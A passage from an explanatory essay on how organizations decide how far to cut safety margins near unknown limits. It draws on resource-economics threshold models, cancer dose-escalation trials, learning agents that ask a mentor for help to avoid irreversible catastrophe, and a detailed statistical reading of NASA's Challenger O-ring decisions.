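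In their work on self-driving cars, Bishop and colleagues developed this reply into a method for deciding how far to trust a new system. They start from the assessor's confidence that the system has no dangerous design fault, then assume the worst about everything else. The result depends on the length of the future period relative to the past one. One more flight after 24 adds about 4 percent to the record. According to their calculations, a reviewer who was initially only 53 percent sure that the shuttle had no fatal design fault could be 99 percent confident of one more safe flight. To be equally confident of 24 more, the reviewer would have had to start about 96 percent sure. A record of safe operation can thus support a modest claim about the near future even when it cannot support one about the system's whole life.

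This would be a fair defense of one more launch, though even 99 percent confidence leaves a risk of 1 in 100, the same as the engineers' figure. The defense also depends on conditions that the shuttle did not meet. Bishop and colleagues require that the system and the way people use it stay the same, and they warn against using summer operation to predict how a system will behave in winter. The cold on the morning of Challenger's last launch broke that condition, regardless of what earlier flights showed about temperature and O-ring damage.

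The method also requires a clean record. Strigini (2025), in a workshop talk on new airliners, said that safe operation rightly reassures people when it is free of surprises and strictly monitored. The shuttle's flights had been full of surprises. Feynman argued that if the chance of failure was 1 in 100,000, NASA should have seen an almost unbroken string of perfect flights, whereas a much higher chance would produce troubles and near failures. Hot gas had reached O-rings it was never supposed to touch. If such damage was ten times as likely under the engineers' estimate as under the managers', seeing it once would have outweighed all 24 successes and left the evidence favoring the engineers by about eight to one. The factor of ten is invented, but any factor above 1.27 would have left the evidence in the engineers' favor.

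NASA officials answered that they could calculate how far the erosion would go. Feynman found that their calculation was based on the assumption that erosion varied as the 0.58 power of the heat reaching the ring. The exponent came from fitting a line to data on a similar material, and some of the data points were twice the fitted value while others were half of it. If the calculation predicted that hot gas would erode a third of the radius, the actual erosion could therefore be two-thirds, even before allowing for the uncertain strength of the gas jet, which depended on holes in the putty. Feynman also noticed that officials who set aside the failure record of other rockets because those carried no crew still cited the "historically" high success of crewed flights.

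Feynman asked for too much when he wrote that the absence of a catastrophe was no guarantee for the next flight unless people completely understood the danger. Hardly any machine would pass that test. He was more practical about the shuttle's main engines, which had failed seriously perhaps 16 times in about 250,000 seconds of running, 13 times in the first half and three in the second. Feynman took this as a sign that engineers had solved many of the early problems. He then guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise, a rate of about 1 in 500 per engine per mission, not counting the known problems that remained. So he was willing to draw conclusions from past operation, and even to credit an improvement, when the record included the failures.

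## How far to push a limit whose position is unknown

How far an organization should push a limit depends on the possible gains and losses as well as the risk. Economists who study natural resources have worked out the best policy for some simple cases. Their main result suggests that a sensible experimenter would not keep trimming the safety margin after every success.

### One step or none

Suppose a town draws fresh water from an underground reservoir near the sea. Rain refills the reservoir every year, but if the town takes too much in any one year, salt water will seep in and ruin the reservoir permanently. The town knows that its present use is safe, but not how much more it could take. Diekert (2017), in *Threatening thresholds?*, studied how far the users of such a resource should raise their consumption, and in how many steps. He concluded that they should experiment once or not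 at all.

The result depends on three conditions: the limit does not move, crossing it is equally disastrous however far one goes past it, and trying a higher load is the only way to learn more about where it is.

In a simplified version of the argument, let x be the increase in load above the level known to be safe. Let b(x) be the yearly benefit of operating at that load, and let S(x), as before, be the probability that the limit lies above x. An operator who moves to x and stays there receives b(x) every year if the system survives and nothing if it fails. The best choice, x*, is therefore the x that maximizes S(x) × b(x).

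Suppose the operator moves to x* and the system survives. Raising the load further to y would succeed with probability S(y)/S(x*), which is one minus the step risk, so the expected benefit would be S(y)b(y)/S(x*) a year. Staying at x* yields b(x*) a year. Because x* maximizes S(x)b(x), staying is at least as good.

Approaching x* in stages does not help either. The chance of reaching x* through an intermediate load h is S(h) × S(x*)/S(h), which equals S(x*), the chance for a single step. The stages only delay the gain, because in the first year the operator expects S(h)b(h) instead of the larger S(x*)b(x*). In Diekert's main version, users get the extra water for a year even if taking it ruins the reservoir, but he shows that the conclusion also holds if they get it only when the reservoir survives.

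Suppose, for example, that the limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and that b(x) = B + x. B is the benefit the operator already has, on a scale where using the whole range would add 1. The operator then maximizes (1 − x)(B + x), so the best step is (1 − B)/2, or zero if B is 1 or more.

| Benefit already in hand (B) | Best step | Chance of disaster | Expected yearly benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
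| 0 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 25% | 0.56 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 1 |

People with more to lose should push less. Diekert proved this for his more general model too, and summed it up as "the more the decision maker knows, the less she wants to learn." Someone who already knows that a high level of use is safe would risk a lot for little gain by experimenting further.

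The best step can still be very dangerous. An operator with nothing to lose should accept a 50 percent chance of disaster. At the other end of the table, with B at 0.8, the operator accepts a 10 percent chance of losing everything to raise the expected benefit only from 0.80 to 0.81. If the limit lay between 0 and 0.9 instead, the same step would bring no expected gain. An operator who was unsure of the range, or who disliked gambling, would do better to stay put.

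The best step size depends on the shape of the belief about the limit. Under the exponential belief from the previous section, the best step is 1 − B, twice as large as under the uniform belief. Under the long-tailed belief, the operator should go straight to the highest load the equipment can reach if B is below 1, because the expected benefit keeps rising with the load, and should not move if B is above 1. Diekert's general proof does not cover the long-tailed belief, because he assumes that a step of a given size never becomes safer as the load rises. The operator still has no reason to stop partway and then continue, even though each success makes the next step safer under this belief.

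### Why success is not a reason to continue

Starbuck and Milliken describe managers who take each success as a reason to cut safety margins again. Diekert's operator has already allowed for success when choosing how far to go. With B at 0.5, the operator moves to 0.25 because that is the best place to be if the system survives. Once it has survived, the operator has a benefit of 0.75, and the limit lies somewhere in the remaining 0.75 of the range. A further step of 0.05 would have a 1 in 15 chance of destroying that benefit and would slightly lower the expected benefit, from 0.75 to 0.747.

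Rational experimentation alone therefore does not lead to repeated trimming. Either something has changed since the last step, one of Diekert's conditions does not hold, or the people making the cuts have overlooked something. They could easily overlook the growing value of what they already have. If a manager considers only the size of the next cut after each success, they can always justify another small one.

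An organization may have good reason to take small steps, since it may be unable to change its equipment or retrain its staff all at once. Diekert finds that users who can raise their consumption only by a fixed amount each year should take several steps, though with a more cautious plan overall. In the simplified example, such an operator would still stop at 0.25, whether it took one year or five to get there. An organization can test its reasoning by writing down a stopping point before the first cut. If the stopping point keeps moving after successes and nothing else has changed, it is not following this kind of plan.

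Divided responsibility increases the risk, because each person who shares a resource keeps the gain from taking more but bears only part of the loss if it collapses. Diekert worked out an example in which the limit is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range and each extra unit of water is worth less than the one before. Suppose current use is a fifth of the range and people value next year's benefits at 95 percent of this year's. By his formulas, a single owner would raise use by about 0.15 of the range, with an 18 percent chance of disaster. Ten users acting separately would raise it by about 0.27, with a 34 percent chance. Something similar may happen inside an organization if a manager gets the credit for a saving and other people bear most of the harm from an accident. But the ten users still raise their use only once, so divided responsibility better explains why a cut in a safety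 margin might be too large than why cuts continue.

### Good reasons for another step

A later step may be reasonable when circumstances change. Suppose the operator with B at 0.5 has stopped at 0.25, and an unexpected rise in demand doubles the value of every unit of extra load. The benefit is now 0.5 + 2x, and the best load rises to 0.375. Going there carries a 1 in 6 chance of disaster. The new demand justifies this second step, which the earlier success only made possible. In this example, no rise in demand would justify going past 0.5. Diekert describes a related case in which users gradually consume more because the resource itself grows each year.

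Warnings can make small steps far better than a large one. Suppose a visible crack always appears once the load is within 0.1 of the limit. An operator who raises the load in very small steps and stops at the first crack will never reach the limit. With B at 0.5, the average benefit at the stopping point is about 0.9, compared with 0.56 for the best single step. If the crack failed to appear in one case in ten, and all of those cases ended in disaster, the average would still be about 0.81.

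This strategy works only if the steps are shorter than the distance at which the warning appears, and if the operator stops when it does. An operator who sees the crack, notes that the system still works and carries on will eventually cross the limit. The warning must also be caused by being close to the limit. If cracks appear at random, stopping at the first one wastes capacity, and seeing no cracks is little reassurance. Diekert left early warnings to future research, but he noted that they might make it possible to learn where a threshold is without the risk of crossing it.

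Small steps also make sense when harm grows with the distance past the limit. Suppose an operator covers a distance d in one step, and the limit is equally likely to be anywhere along the way. If the operator crosses it, the average overshoot is d/2. With ten equal steps, the chance of crossing the limit is the same, but the average overshoot is only d/20. If harm is proportional to the overshoot and the operator backs off after crossing, the expected harm falls by nine-tenths. If every overshoot is equally disastrous, taking ten steps doesn't reduce the expected harm, because the chance of crossing is unchanged.

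Diekert found that experimenting repeatedly can be best if the value left after a collapse falls steeply enough as the overshoot grows. He cites a 1991 model by the economist Rafael Rob, in which an industry expands to serve a market of unknown size. Building too much capacity is very expensive, while building too little can be corrected later, so the industry should grow gradually. The same reasoning would justify trimming a safety margin in stages if a small overshoot did only minor damage and people recognized the damage as a sign they had passed the limit.

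### Disasters that arrive late

The discussion so far assumes that an operator who crosses the limit finds out at once, but many systems fail only after a delay, as when ice sheets melt or metal corrodes. A year without a disaster after a step may then mean either that the step was safe or that the disaster hasn't happened yet.

Diekert argued that a delay between crossing the limit and the disaster does not by itself justify repeated experiments. Users of the resource cannot undo their past steps, so the chance that a disaster is already coming affects their plans much as a higher discount rate would. They care less about the distant future because they may lose the resource anyway, but this gives them no reason to split one experiment into several.

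Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, reach a different conclusion by allowing people to retreat. They compare the situation to skating on thin ice. The ice begins to crack at some distance from the shore but holds for a while. A skater who turns back in time will be closer to the shore when it breaks and will come to less harm. In their model, however, nobody can observe the first crack, so the planner learns that something has gone wrong only when the disaster arrives.

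The "legacy of the past" is the probability that past steps have already set off a disaster, given that none has yet occurred. Suppose a single step had a 10 percent chance of setting off a disaster, which would take five years to arrive on average, with the same chance of arriving each year until it did. The legacy would fall from 10 percent to about 4 percent after five years without a disaster, and to about 1.5 percent after ten.

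The risk left by past steps can be large even when nothing has gone wrong yet. Suppose an organization takes one such step every year, and each has a 10 percent chance of setting off a disaster if the earlier ones did not. If no disaster has occurred by the time of the fifth step, there is a 32 percent chance immediately afterward that one is already on its way. If the organization had waited five years between steps, that chance would be 16 percent. After ten more years without a disaster, the chance for the organization that took annual steps would fall to about 6 percent. Two organizations with equally thin margins and no disasters so far can therefore face very different risks, depending on how quickly they reduced their margins.

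How the planner should respond to the legacy depends on how much good a retreat would do. Liski and Salanié compare the level at which the planner would stop experimenting if certain that no disaster was on its way with the level the planner would aim for if certain that one was.

If retreating would barely reduce the damage, the second level is higher than the first, and the planner should keep going up to some point between them and then stop. A greater legacy justifies going further, because the planner may as well enjoy the benefits while they last. Liski and Salanié call this fatalism. They simulate a pandemic that could overwhelm the health system. In the simulation, a planner who puts great weight on economic activity would let infections rise to 50 on the model's scale if certain that no breakdown was coming, and to 110 if certain that one was.

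If retreating would greatly reduce the damage, a greater legacy justifies more caution. In another simulation, infections begin at 230, and the planner gives more weight to saving lives. The best policy is a complete lockdown, relaxed gradually as time passes without a breakdown and one seems less likely. Infections eventually return to 230. More generally, if earlier experiments stopped short of the level that would be best if no disaster were on the way, the planner should retreat, wait, and later push beyond the old record. Repeated experiments can be rational here because the planner learns something by waiting that it didn't know when it took the earlier step.

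This is a better defense of gradual trimming than success alone, but it requires patience and a rough idea of how long disasters take to arrive. If the average delay in the example above were 50 years instead of five, five years without a disaster would lower the legacy of a single 10 percent step only to about 9 percent.

*Gradual learning from incremental actions* (Laiho, Murto and Salmi, 2025) studies late evidence in a setting without catastrophes. People decide when to adopt a technology that may turn out to be unprofitable, and they cannot reverse the decision. Each adopter produces a continuing stream of evidence that everyone can see. Faster adoption produces more evidence, but waiting lets later adopters decide with better evidence. The best plan for society is to expand adoption only when public confidence reaches a new high. Individuals acting alone expand too slowly because they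 ignore the value of their experience to others. Diekert's water users usually make the opposite mistake because they impose risks on one another. Independent decision-makers may therefore push too slowly or too hard, depending partly on whether they mainly share information or danger.

### When chance pushes the system

Operators do not fully control the load on most systems. A dry year lowers a reservoir even if nobody takes more water. *A Class of Singular Control Problems with Tipping Points* (Décamps, Gensbittel and colleagues, 2026) adds random shocks of this kind to a model of a resource that deteriorates permanently if reserves fall below an unknown level.

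As long as reserves stay above their lowest level so far, the manager runs no immediate risk of crossing the tipping point but learns nothing about where it is. When reserves fall to a new low without crossing it, as when a reservoir survives a severe drought, the manager can rule out every tipping point above that low.

In their solution, the manager lets reserves build up to a certain level and extracts anything above it. After the reservoir survives a new low, that level either stays the same or falls. A rational manager may therefore keep a smaller reserve after a narrow escape, and may do so repeatedly. This is closer to organizational fine-tuning than anything in Diekert's basic model. But only surviving a new low can justify a reduction, however many ordinary years pass.

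The model also covers a case where the harm depends on how far extraction goes past the tipping point. When reserves are high, the manager may want to reduce them quickly, but a single large extraction could go far past that point and leave too little for managing the damaged resource. Décamps and colleagues show that the manager should then extract very fast but continuously, so that the tipping point is noticed as soon as it is reached. This works only because the manager sees the change at once and can stop.

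### Dose by dose

Early trials of cancer drugs provide a practical example of gradual probing. Doctors giving a new drug to people for the first time do not know what dose will cause unacceptable side effects. One common procedure, the 3+3 rule, begins with a low dose and works like this:

1. Doctors give the same dose to three patients and watch them for a set period.
2. If none has a serious side effect, the next three patients get a higher dose.
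3. If one does, three more patients get the same dose. The trial moves up only if none of these three has a serious side effect.
4. If two or more patients at a dose have serious side effects, the doctors stop raising it and generally choose a lower dose for further study.

Suppose a dose seriously harms 30 percent of patients. The chance that none of the first three is harmed is 0.7³, or 34.3 percent. The chance that exactly one is harmed is 3 × 0.3 × 0.7², or 44.1 percent. In that case, the chance that none of the next three is harmed is again 34.3 percent. The chance of moving up to a higher dose is therefore 0.343 + 0.441 × 0.343, or about 49 percent.

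| Patients the dose seriously harms | Chance of moving up from that dose |
|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 20% | 71% |
| 30% | 49% |
| 50% | 17% |

The rule goes past such a harmful dose about half the time, so the trial's safety comes mainly from limiting the harm a wrong decision can do. Three patients provide very little evidence. If none of them has a serious side effect, a harm rate as high as 63 percent is still reasonably plausible by the upper-bound method applied to the shuttle's 24 flights.

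Wrongly raising the dose exposes only a few more patients to it. Doctors watch them closely and can usually stop the drug and treat the side effects. Harm generally increases with the dose, so a dose that is slightly too high tends to cause side effects that doctors can recognize before they become much worse. Many of the patients have few other treatments left, which makes a greater risk acceptable. Later trials test the chosen dose on many more people.

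The procedure also makes it hard to explain away bad results. Doctors decide in advance which side effects count as serious, how long to wait for them, and how many will stop the trial. If one of three patients is harmed, doctors must therefore test more patients at the same dose and can't count the result as a success. The procedure gives less protection if side effects appear after the observation period, or if a small increase can turn a safe dose into a lethal one. In those cases a trial needs longer waits, smaller increases, or better laboratory evidence before anyone receives the drug.

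### Learners that cannot undo a mistake

Computer scientists have studied a more general version of the problem, in which a program, called an agent, learns by choosing actions and receiving rewards. Much of the theory assumes that the agent can recover from any mistake. Without that assumption, an untried action might lead to permanent success or permanent ruin, and the agent may have no way to tell which.

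A common goal for such agents is asymptotic optimality. In its strong form, this means that in any environment a computer could simulate, the agent eventually does as well as possible from its current position. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) gives the example of an agent that destroys itself on its first move. This agent still meets the definition, because nothing it could do afterwards would earn any reward.

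Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that this goal is dangerous as well as too easy to satisfy. An agent that must eventually do well in every possible environment has to keep trying everything, because any action it ruled out might have led to something better. If a course of action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving 5,000 tries is less than 1 percent. Their theorem is that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes permanently inaccessible to the agent. The agent therefore either gets destroyed or loses so much capacity that it can no longer bring about its own destruction.

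The proof assumes that the agent never finds a way to get nearly the maximum reward forever, because an agent that found one could stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues say the conclusion holds even without this assumption for all existing asymptotically optimal agents.

Diekert's operator avoids this fate by settling for a load without finding out whether a better one exists. It can do this because it starts with a belief about where the limit might be and weighs the possible gain against the loss. An organization that insisted on finding the best possible margin, whatever the risk, would be more like the agent in the theorem.

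Alternatively, an agent can let someone else do the dangerous exploring. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent that sometimes hands control to a mentor, more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, examined how much help an agent needs. In their model, each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's overall chance is the product of these chances. The agent never sees them and can only ask a mentor what to do in the current situation.

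Their first result is that, in the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor about a shrinking share of its decisions becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe as the number of decisions grows, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible situations into many regions, where advice about one region doesn't help in the others. The agent has to guess in most regions and is often wrong. Each mistake may be only slightly dangerous, but the risk accumulates. After 100,000 mistakes that each carry a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, the chance of having avoided catastrophe is about 1 in 22,000.

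Their positive result requires further assumptions. The agent must know a set of possible policies that includes the mentor's, and this set must be simple enough to learn from examples. An action the mentor considers right in one situation must also be nearly as safe in similar situations. The agent then follows policies that have agreed with the mentor so far, and asks for help whenever the current situation is too different from any in which the mentor chose the action the agent is considering. As the number of decisions grows, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the share of decisions that need help falls toward zero.

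Progress toward safety can be very slow, and the bounds weaken as it takes more numbers to describe a situation. With one number and a million decisions, the bounds are about 1 percent for the extra chance of catastrophe and about 100,000 for requests for help, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With ten numbers, they are about 52 percent and 720,000. An agent may do much better than these upper bounds in practice, but the bounds offer little assurance in a complicated environment.

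*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the positive result to agents that must earn high rewards as well as avoid disaster. Earlier guarantees mostly assumed agents could recover from every error or began with enough knowledge to stay safe. With a mentor, an agent can start with no knowledge of its environment and still come close to the mentor's performance while asking for help less and less often.

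An organization approaching an unknown limit may have no mentor who knows where that limit is. An experienced engineer can say what has worked before, but may know no better than anyone else where a new design will fail.

The assumption about similar situations is also hard to satisfy near a sharp limit. It requires the danger of an action to change gradually from one situation to the next. Suppose a bridge holds a 25-tonne truck but collapses under anything heavier. A mentor who knows this will allow the 25-tonne truck to cross but refuse one a few kilograms heavier. An agent that has seen only the first decision will find the two trucks almost identical and may send the heavier one across without asking.

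## The Challenger decisions read as experiments

People who experiment sensibly with a safety margin know which margin they are cutting and what result would make them stop. Between 1977 and 1986, NASA and Thiokol made six decisions about the booster joint that can be compared with this standard. For each decision, the questions are whether it cut a margin, whether earlier success was the reason for it, whether anyone meant to learn from it, and whether they could have learned anything from the result.

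### Keeping a joint that opened

In September 1977, Thiokol filled a motor case with water and raised the pressure to about one and a half times that of a firing motor. The case held. Thiokol had calculated that pressure would close the joint, but instruments showed the tang and the inner side of the clevis bending away from each other, a movement engineers called joint rotation. The gap at the first O-ring reached about 0.052 inches.

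The test was a real experiment because it went beyond operating conditions, put no crew at risk and contradicted a prediction. But people disagreed about what it meant. According to *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, Thiokol pointed out that the same rings had gone through 20 pressure cycles and leaked only in the last few. It blamed the repeated squeezing, which would not happen in flight. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, which managed the boosters, blamed the joint. In October 1977 he called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable" and recommended a new tang. The Presidential Commission found that he later wrote two memos, signed by his superior, objecting to the design. The first warned of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure."

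A test with fresh rings and a single cycle at flight pressure might have settled whether the joint opened. The Commission found that Thiokol scheduled no further tests specifically to confirm or disprove the opening. Other tests in 1978 again showed more movement than predicted, and Thiokol questioned the measurements. In August 1985 the two sides agreed to a "referee" test, which was still unfinished when Challenger launched.

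*The Challenger Accident* reports that Marshall's managers kept the design mainly because full-size motors kept firing successfully on test stands, including seven before the first shuttle flight. But after assembling these motors, engineers had crawled inside and packed extra putty into any gaps, which they did not do for flight motors. The firings therefore revealed little about a joint with gaps in its putty, and gas coming through such gaps later damaged the rings. In 1980 a NASA review committee asked for firings at temperatures from 40 to 90°F and for tests that deliberately ran to failure, but NASA flew the shuttle without doing these tests.

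Earlier success thus gave NASA a reason to keep the joint, but keeping it left the safety margin unchanged. That margin had turned out to be smaller than anyone had thought.

### Lighter cases and a lost backup

The clearest example of trimming is the lighter steel case, which first flew on the sixth mission in April 1983. It let the shuttle carry more cargo but put more strain on the joint's weak point. The joint rotated because it was stiffer than the case walls on either side, which bulged under pressure, and the lighter case's thinner walls bulged more. NASA also adopted a more powerful motor. At a briefing in August 1985, Marshall and Thiokol listed greater motor pressure among the causes of heat damage to the rings.

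In one of Thiokol's ground tests of the lighter case, the center joint moved only 0.030 inches, which Thiokol took as evidence that the second ring would stay in place. But the ground tests, together with high-pressure tests of the O-rings in May 1982, led Marshall's managers to accept, five years after Ray's report, that the second ring might stop working once the motor reached 40 percent of its maximum expected pressure.

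On December 17, 1982, Marshall therefore changed the joint's classification from "criticality 1R" to "criticality 1." The R stood for redundant. The new classification meant that the failure of one ring could cause the loss of the shuttle and its crew. NASA's rules required systems of this kind to survive a single failure, so the joint no longer complied. L. Michael Weeks, an official at NASA headquarters, gave final approval for a waiver on March 28, 1983, a week before the sixth flight. Two NASA managers told the Commission that the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead, but Weeks denied any connection.

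The waiver removed a required margin on paper without changing the hardware. Its supporters relied on past success, including eight test firings and five flights without a leak, and on the record of the Titan rocket. This record showed little about the second ring in each joint, because the Titan had only one ring per joint and the first ring had held on the shuttle's flights. Glynn Lunney, a former manager of the shuttle program who was involved in the waiver, told the Commission that he had expected both rings to work except when the parts of a joint fitted unusually badly. Asked whether experience had shown this, he replied, "No, I don't know of any experience showing that." Nobody planned the next flights to test whether both rings would work.

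NASA already had a promising repair. In May 1982 it had chosen Hercules, another contractor, to develop a booster case of graphite fiber and epoxy. The case's joints would have a steel lip, called a capture feature, that kept the tang and clevis from spreading apart. Marshall's engineers debated adding the lip to the steel cases but decided to wait for tests of the new case, which was first fired at full scale in October 1984.

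### The leak check as a confounded experiment

Workers checked each joint after assembly by forcing gas between its two O-rings and seeing whether the pressure held. At first they used 50 pounds per square inch (psi). Putty alone could withstand that, so a badly seated first ring might pass the check because the putty behind it held the gas in. The problem grew worse in the summer of 1983, when NASA replaced the original putty, which its maker had stopped producing, with a brand that was harder to pack. NASA raised the pressure in the field joints to 100 psi and then, from the tenth flight in February 1984, to 200 psi.

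At 200 psi, the gas used in the leak check blew through the putty, so the putty could no longer hide a ring that did not seal. But the gas also left holes about an inch wide in the putty. At ignition, burning gas could shoot through a hole and strike one spot on the first ring. The check also pushed the first ring to the wrong side of its groove, so it had to slide back before it could seal.

This decision doesn't fit the idea of organizational fine-tuning well. Failed checks prompted it, not a run of successes, and its main aim was greater safety. It also saved money, because workers had to take a booster apart and restack it whenever a joint failed the check. In effect, NASA gave up some of the putty's protection to learn more about the condition of the rings. This was worthwhile if the higher pressure caught more dangerous rings than it created, but nobody had measured either number.

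People at NASA and Thiokol knew about the side effect. When a Commission member observed that damage had increased after the change to 200 psi, Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, answered, "We realized that." The Commission reported one case of field-joint damage in the first nine flights and some damage on over half the missions after the change. Its flight-by-flight table shows a smaller increase. The boosters from the fourth flight sank, so inspectors examined eight of the first nine pairs of boosters and found damage on one. After the change, they found damage on six of 15 flights, including one where the ring showed only signs of heat.

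The leak check may not explain the increase from one in eight to six in 15, because every launch with a joint temperature of 63°F or below also came after the change. Separating the flights by temperature, as in the table below, gives a different result. The table, calculated from the Commission's data, also covers the nozzle joints, which connected the nozzle to the motor and also had two rings and putty. NASA raised the pressure in these joints later than in the field joints. Each entry is the number of flights with damage out of the number inspected.

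| Leak-check pressure | Field joints, 66°F or above | Field joints, 63°F or below | Nozzle joints, 66°F or above | Nozzle joints, 63°F or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 psi | 1 of 6 | no flights | 1 of 7 | no flights |
| 100 psi | 0 of 2 | no flights | 2 of 5 | 3 of 3 |
| 200 psi | 2 of 11 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 7 | 1 of 1 |

On warm flights, field-joint damage was about as common with the leak check at 200 psi as at lower pressures. Most of the apparent effect of pressure on these joints came from the four cold launches. But in the nozzle joints, damage on warm flights rose steadily with pressure, from one in seven to six in seven. The leak check therefore probably harmed the nozzle joints, while cold explains the field-joint damage better than pressure does.

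The National Research Council's *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*, an appendix to its 1988 review of shuttle safety, found the same thing in the field joints by a more formal method. It used the 23 inspected flights to estimate the effects of temperature and pressure together. Erosion was clearly greater at lower temperatures, but pressure had no statistically significant effect. The appendix called this "curious" because the Commission had named holes caused by high pressure as a source of erosion. But there were no cold launches at lower pressures, so it was impossible to tell from these flights whether high pressure made cold more dangerous.

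The change of putty may also account for some of the increase in nozzle damage, because six of the seven flights with nozzles checked at 50 psi had the old putty. Two brands of putty, three pressures, and warm or cold weather make 12 possible combinations. The field joints flew with four of them: old putty at 50 psi in warm weather, new putty at 100 psi in warm weather, and new putty at 200 psi in both warm and cold weather.

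Ground tests could have filled in the missing combinations. In December 1983, Marshall told Thiokol to find out how the leak check affected the putty, and in March 1985 Marshall complained in a memo that Thiokol had taken no action. Robison, Hoeker and Young (2002), writing with Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers who opposed the Challenger launch, report that the engineers asked for putty tests but nobody approved them. They argue that without these tests, nobody could tell whether the damage came from the higher pressure, variation in the putty, both or something else. Thiokol did fire a small rocket motor into a chamber containing a piece of O-ring, and the O-ring suffered no damage in tests without putty. The result favored a different joint design, but NASA kept the putty for the time being.

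### A limit for acceptable erosion

The O-rings were not supposed to erode at all, but the second flight, in November 1981, eroded one to a depth of 0.053 inches, the worst ever found in a field joint on a recovered booster. Nobody mentioned this at the reviews for the third flight. After the tenth flight damaged rings in both a field joint and a nozzle joint, Thiokol calculated that erosion could go no deeper than 0.090 inches. In a laboratory test, a ring with simulated erosion of 0.095 inches had still sealed at 3,000 psi, about three times the pressure in the motor. In March 1984, NASA accepted the possibility of erosion and approved the next flight.

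Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, later told the Commission that the margin was about two and a half. He divided 0.125 inches, a loss that rings had survived in later tests, by the 0.053 inches seen in flight. The reviews in 1984 had compared 0.095 with 0.090, a margin of less than 6 percent. Feynman showed in his criticism of the calculation that its error could be far larger than that margin.

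This decision relaxed a standard, largely because the damaged rings had still sealed on earlier flights. It also came closest to a proper experiment, because NASA had stated in advance how deep the erosion could go, and a flight could prove that limit wrong. Headquarters also ordered a formal review of the joints, but Thiokol and Marshall did not deliver the final response until August 1985.

By then a flight had exceeded the limit. In June 1985, engineers took apart a nozzle joint from the 17th flight and found that the first ring had eroded by 0.171 inches and had never sealed. The second ring had held but had also eroded. Thiokol had recently lowered its calculated maximum erosion to 0.070 inches, less than half of what the first ring had lost.

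Marshall imposed a launch constraint, which was supposed to stop flights until someone had fixed the problem or shown that it would not recur. Mulloy waived it for each of the next six flights and then for Challenger. He explained that the calculated limit applied only to rings that sealed, and that a leak check at 100 psi had missed a bad one. A check at 200 psi, he said, guaranteed that a ring could seal.

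This was a reasonable explanation, and later flights could have tested it. The Commission's table shows soot behind nozzle rings checked at 200 psi on the 18th, 23rd and 24th flights. A ring can let a little gas past and then seal, so the soot did not refute Mulloy, but it was a reason to re-examine his explanation. Instead, according to *The Challenger Accident*, Mulloy told headquarters after the 23rd and 24th flights that there had been no flight anomalies. He later acknowledged that because NASA now expected erosion, it no longer counted erosion as an anomaly to resolve before the next launch. NASA had therefore stopped treating damage as evidence when it fell within past experience.

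Thiokol built its computer model of erosion, ORING, from flights and tests that had never ended in disaster, so the model was poorly suited to predicting one. It still made people at NASA and Thiokol more confident that the joints were safe.

### The launch at 31°F

Before Challenger, the coldest launch was the 15th flight, in January 1985, when the joints were at about 53°F. Hot gas got past the first O-ring in both boosters, and heat reached a second O-ring for the first time. Thiokol told Marshall that cold had made this more likely and that the next flight might show the same behavior, but called the risk acceptable. It did not propose a minimum launch temperature. Thiokol described the temperature change before the flight as the worst in Florida's history, so it seemed unlikely to recur soon.

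Thiokol's engineers followed up with an experiment. They squeezed an O-ring between metal plates, moved the plates apart to imitate the joint opening, and timed how long the ring took to touch both plates again. At 100°F it never lost contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers ended the test.

This test was much easier to interpret than a flight because only the temperature changed between trials. It showed that cold was harmful, but not the temperature at which a joint would fail. Even at 75°F the ring took four times as long to recover as the joint took to open, yet most joints had sealed at about that temperature. In a real motor, gas pressure also helped push the ring into place.

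Robison and colleagues say Thiokol's engineers recommended a 53°F minimum on the evening of January 27, 1986, because it was the limit of previous flight experience. By their account, the engineers believed that no shuttle should fly until the problem was found and fixed, but they had lost that argument the previous August. Their minimum gave NASA a stopping point of the kind a sensible experimenter would set beforehand, but it was a poor one because the flight at 53°F had itself been a warning.

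### What the undamaged flights showed

*Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, 1989) describes a graph that played an important role that evening. It showed only the seven flights with heat damage to field-joint rings, at joint temperatures of 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. The coldest and warmest of these flights had the most damage, so the points formed a rough U, and people concluded that the record showed no evidence of a temperature effect. Robison and colleagues dispute how much data the engineers had. They write that the engineers knew the calculated ring temperatures of only two earlier flights, those at 53°F and 75°F, and that Boisjoly had asked for launch temperatures in September but had not received them.

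The graph left out the 16 inspected flights without damage, all of which had launched at 66°F or above. Of the 23 inspected flights, the four coldest were all damaged, compared with three of the other 19. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones is:

(7 × 6 × 5 × 4)/(23 × 22 × 21 × 20), or about 1 in 250

Among the 15 flights checked at 200 psi, six were damaged, again including the four coldest. The same calculation gives a chance of about 1 in 90, so the change in leak-check pressure does not account for the pattern. A teaching exercise from Montana State University fits a straight line to the number of damaged rings against temperature. With only the damaged flights, a trend at least as strong as the observed one would arise by chance 57 percent of the time, compared with about 0.5 percent with all 23 flights.

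Averages could also hide the pattern. A NASA chart showed erosion of the first ring in 6 of 171 field joints, or 3.5 percent. Those 171 appear to include 138 joints from flights and 33 from ground tests. Erosion affected 4 of the 24 joints on the four cold flights, or 17 percent, and 2 of the 114 joints on the warm flights, or less than 2 percent.

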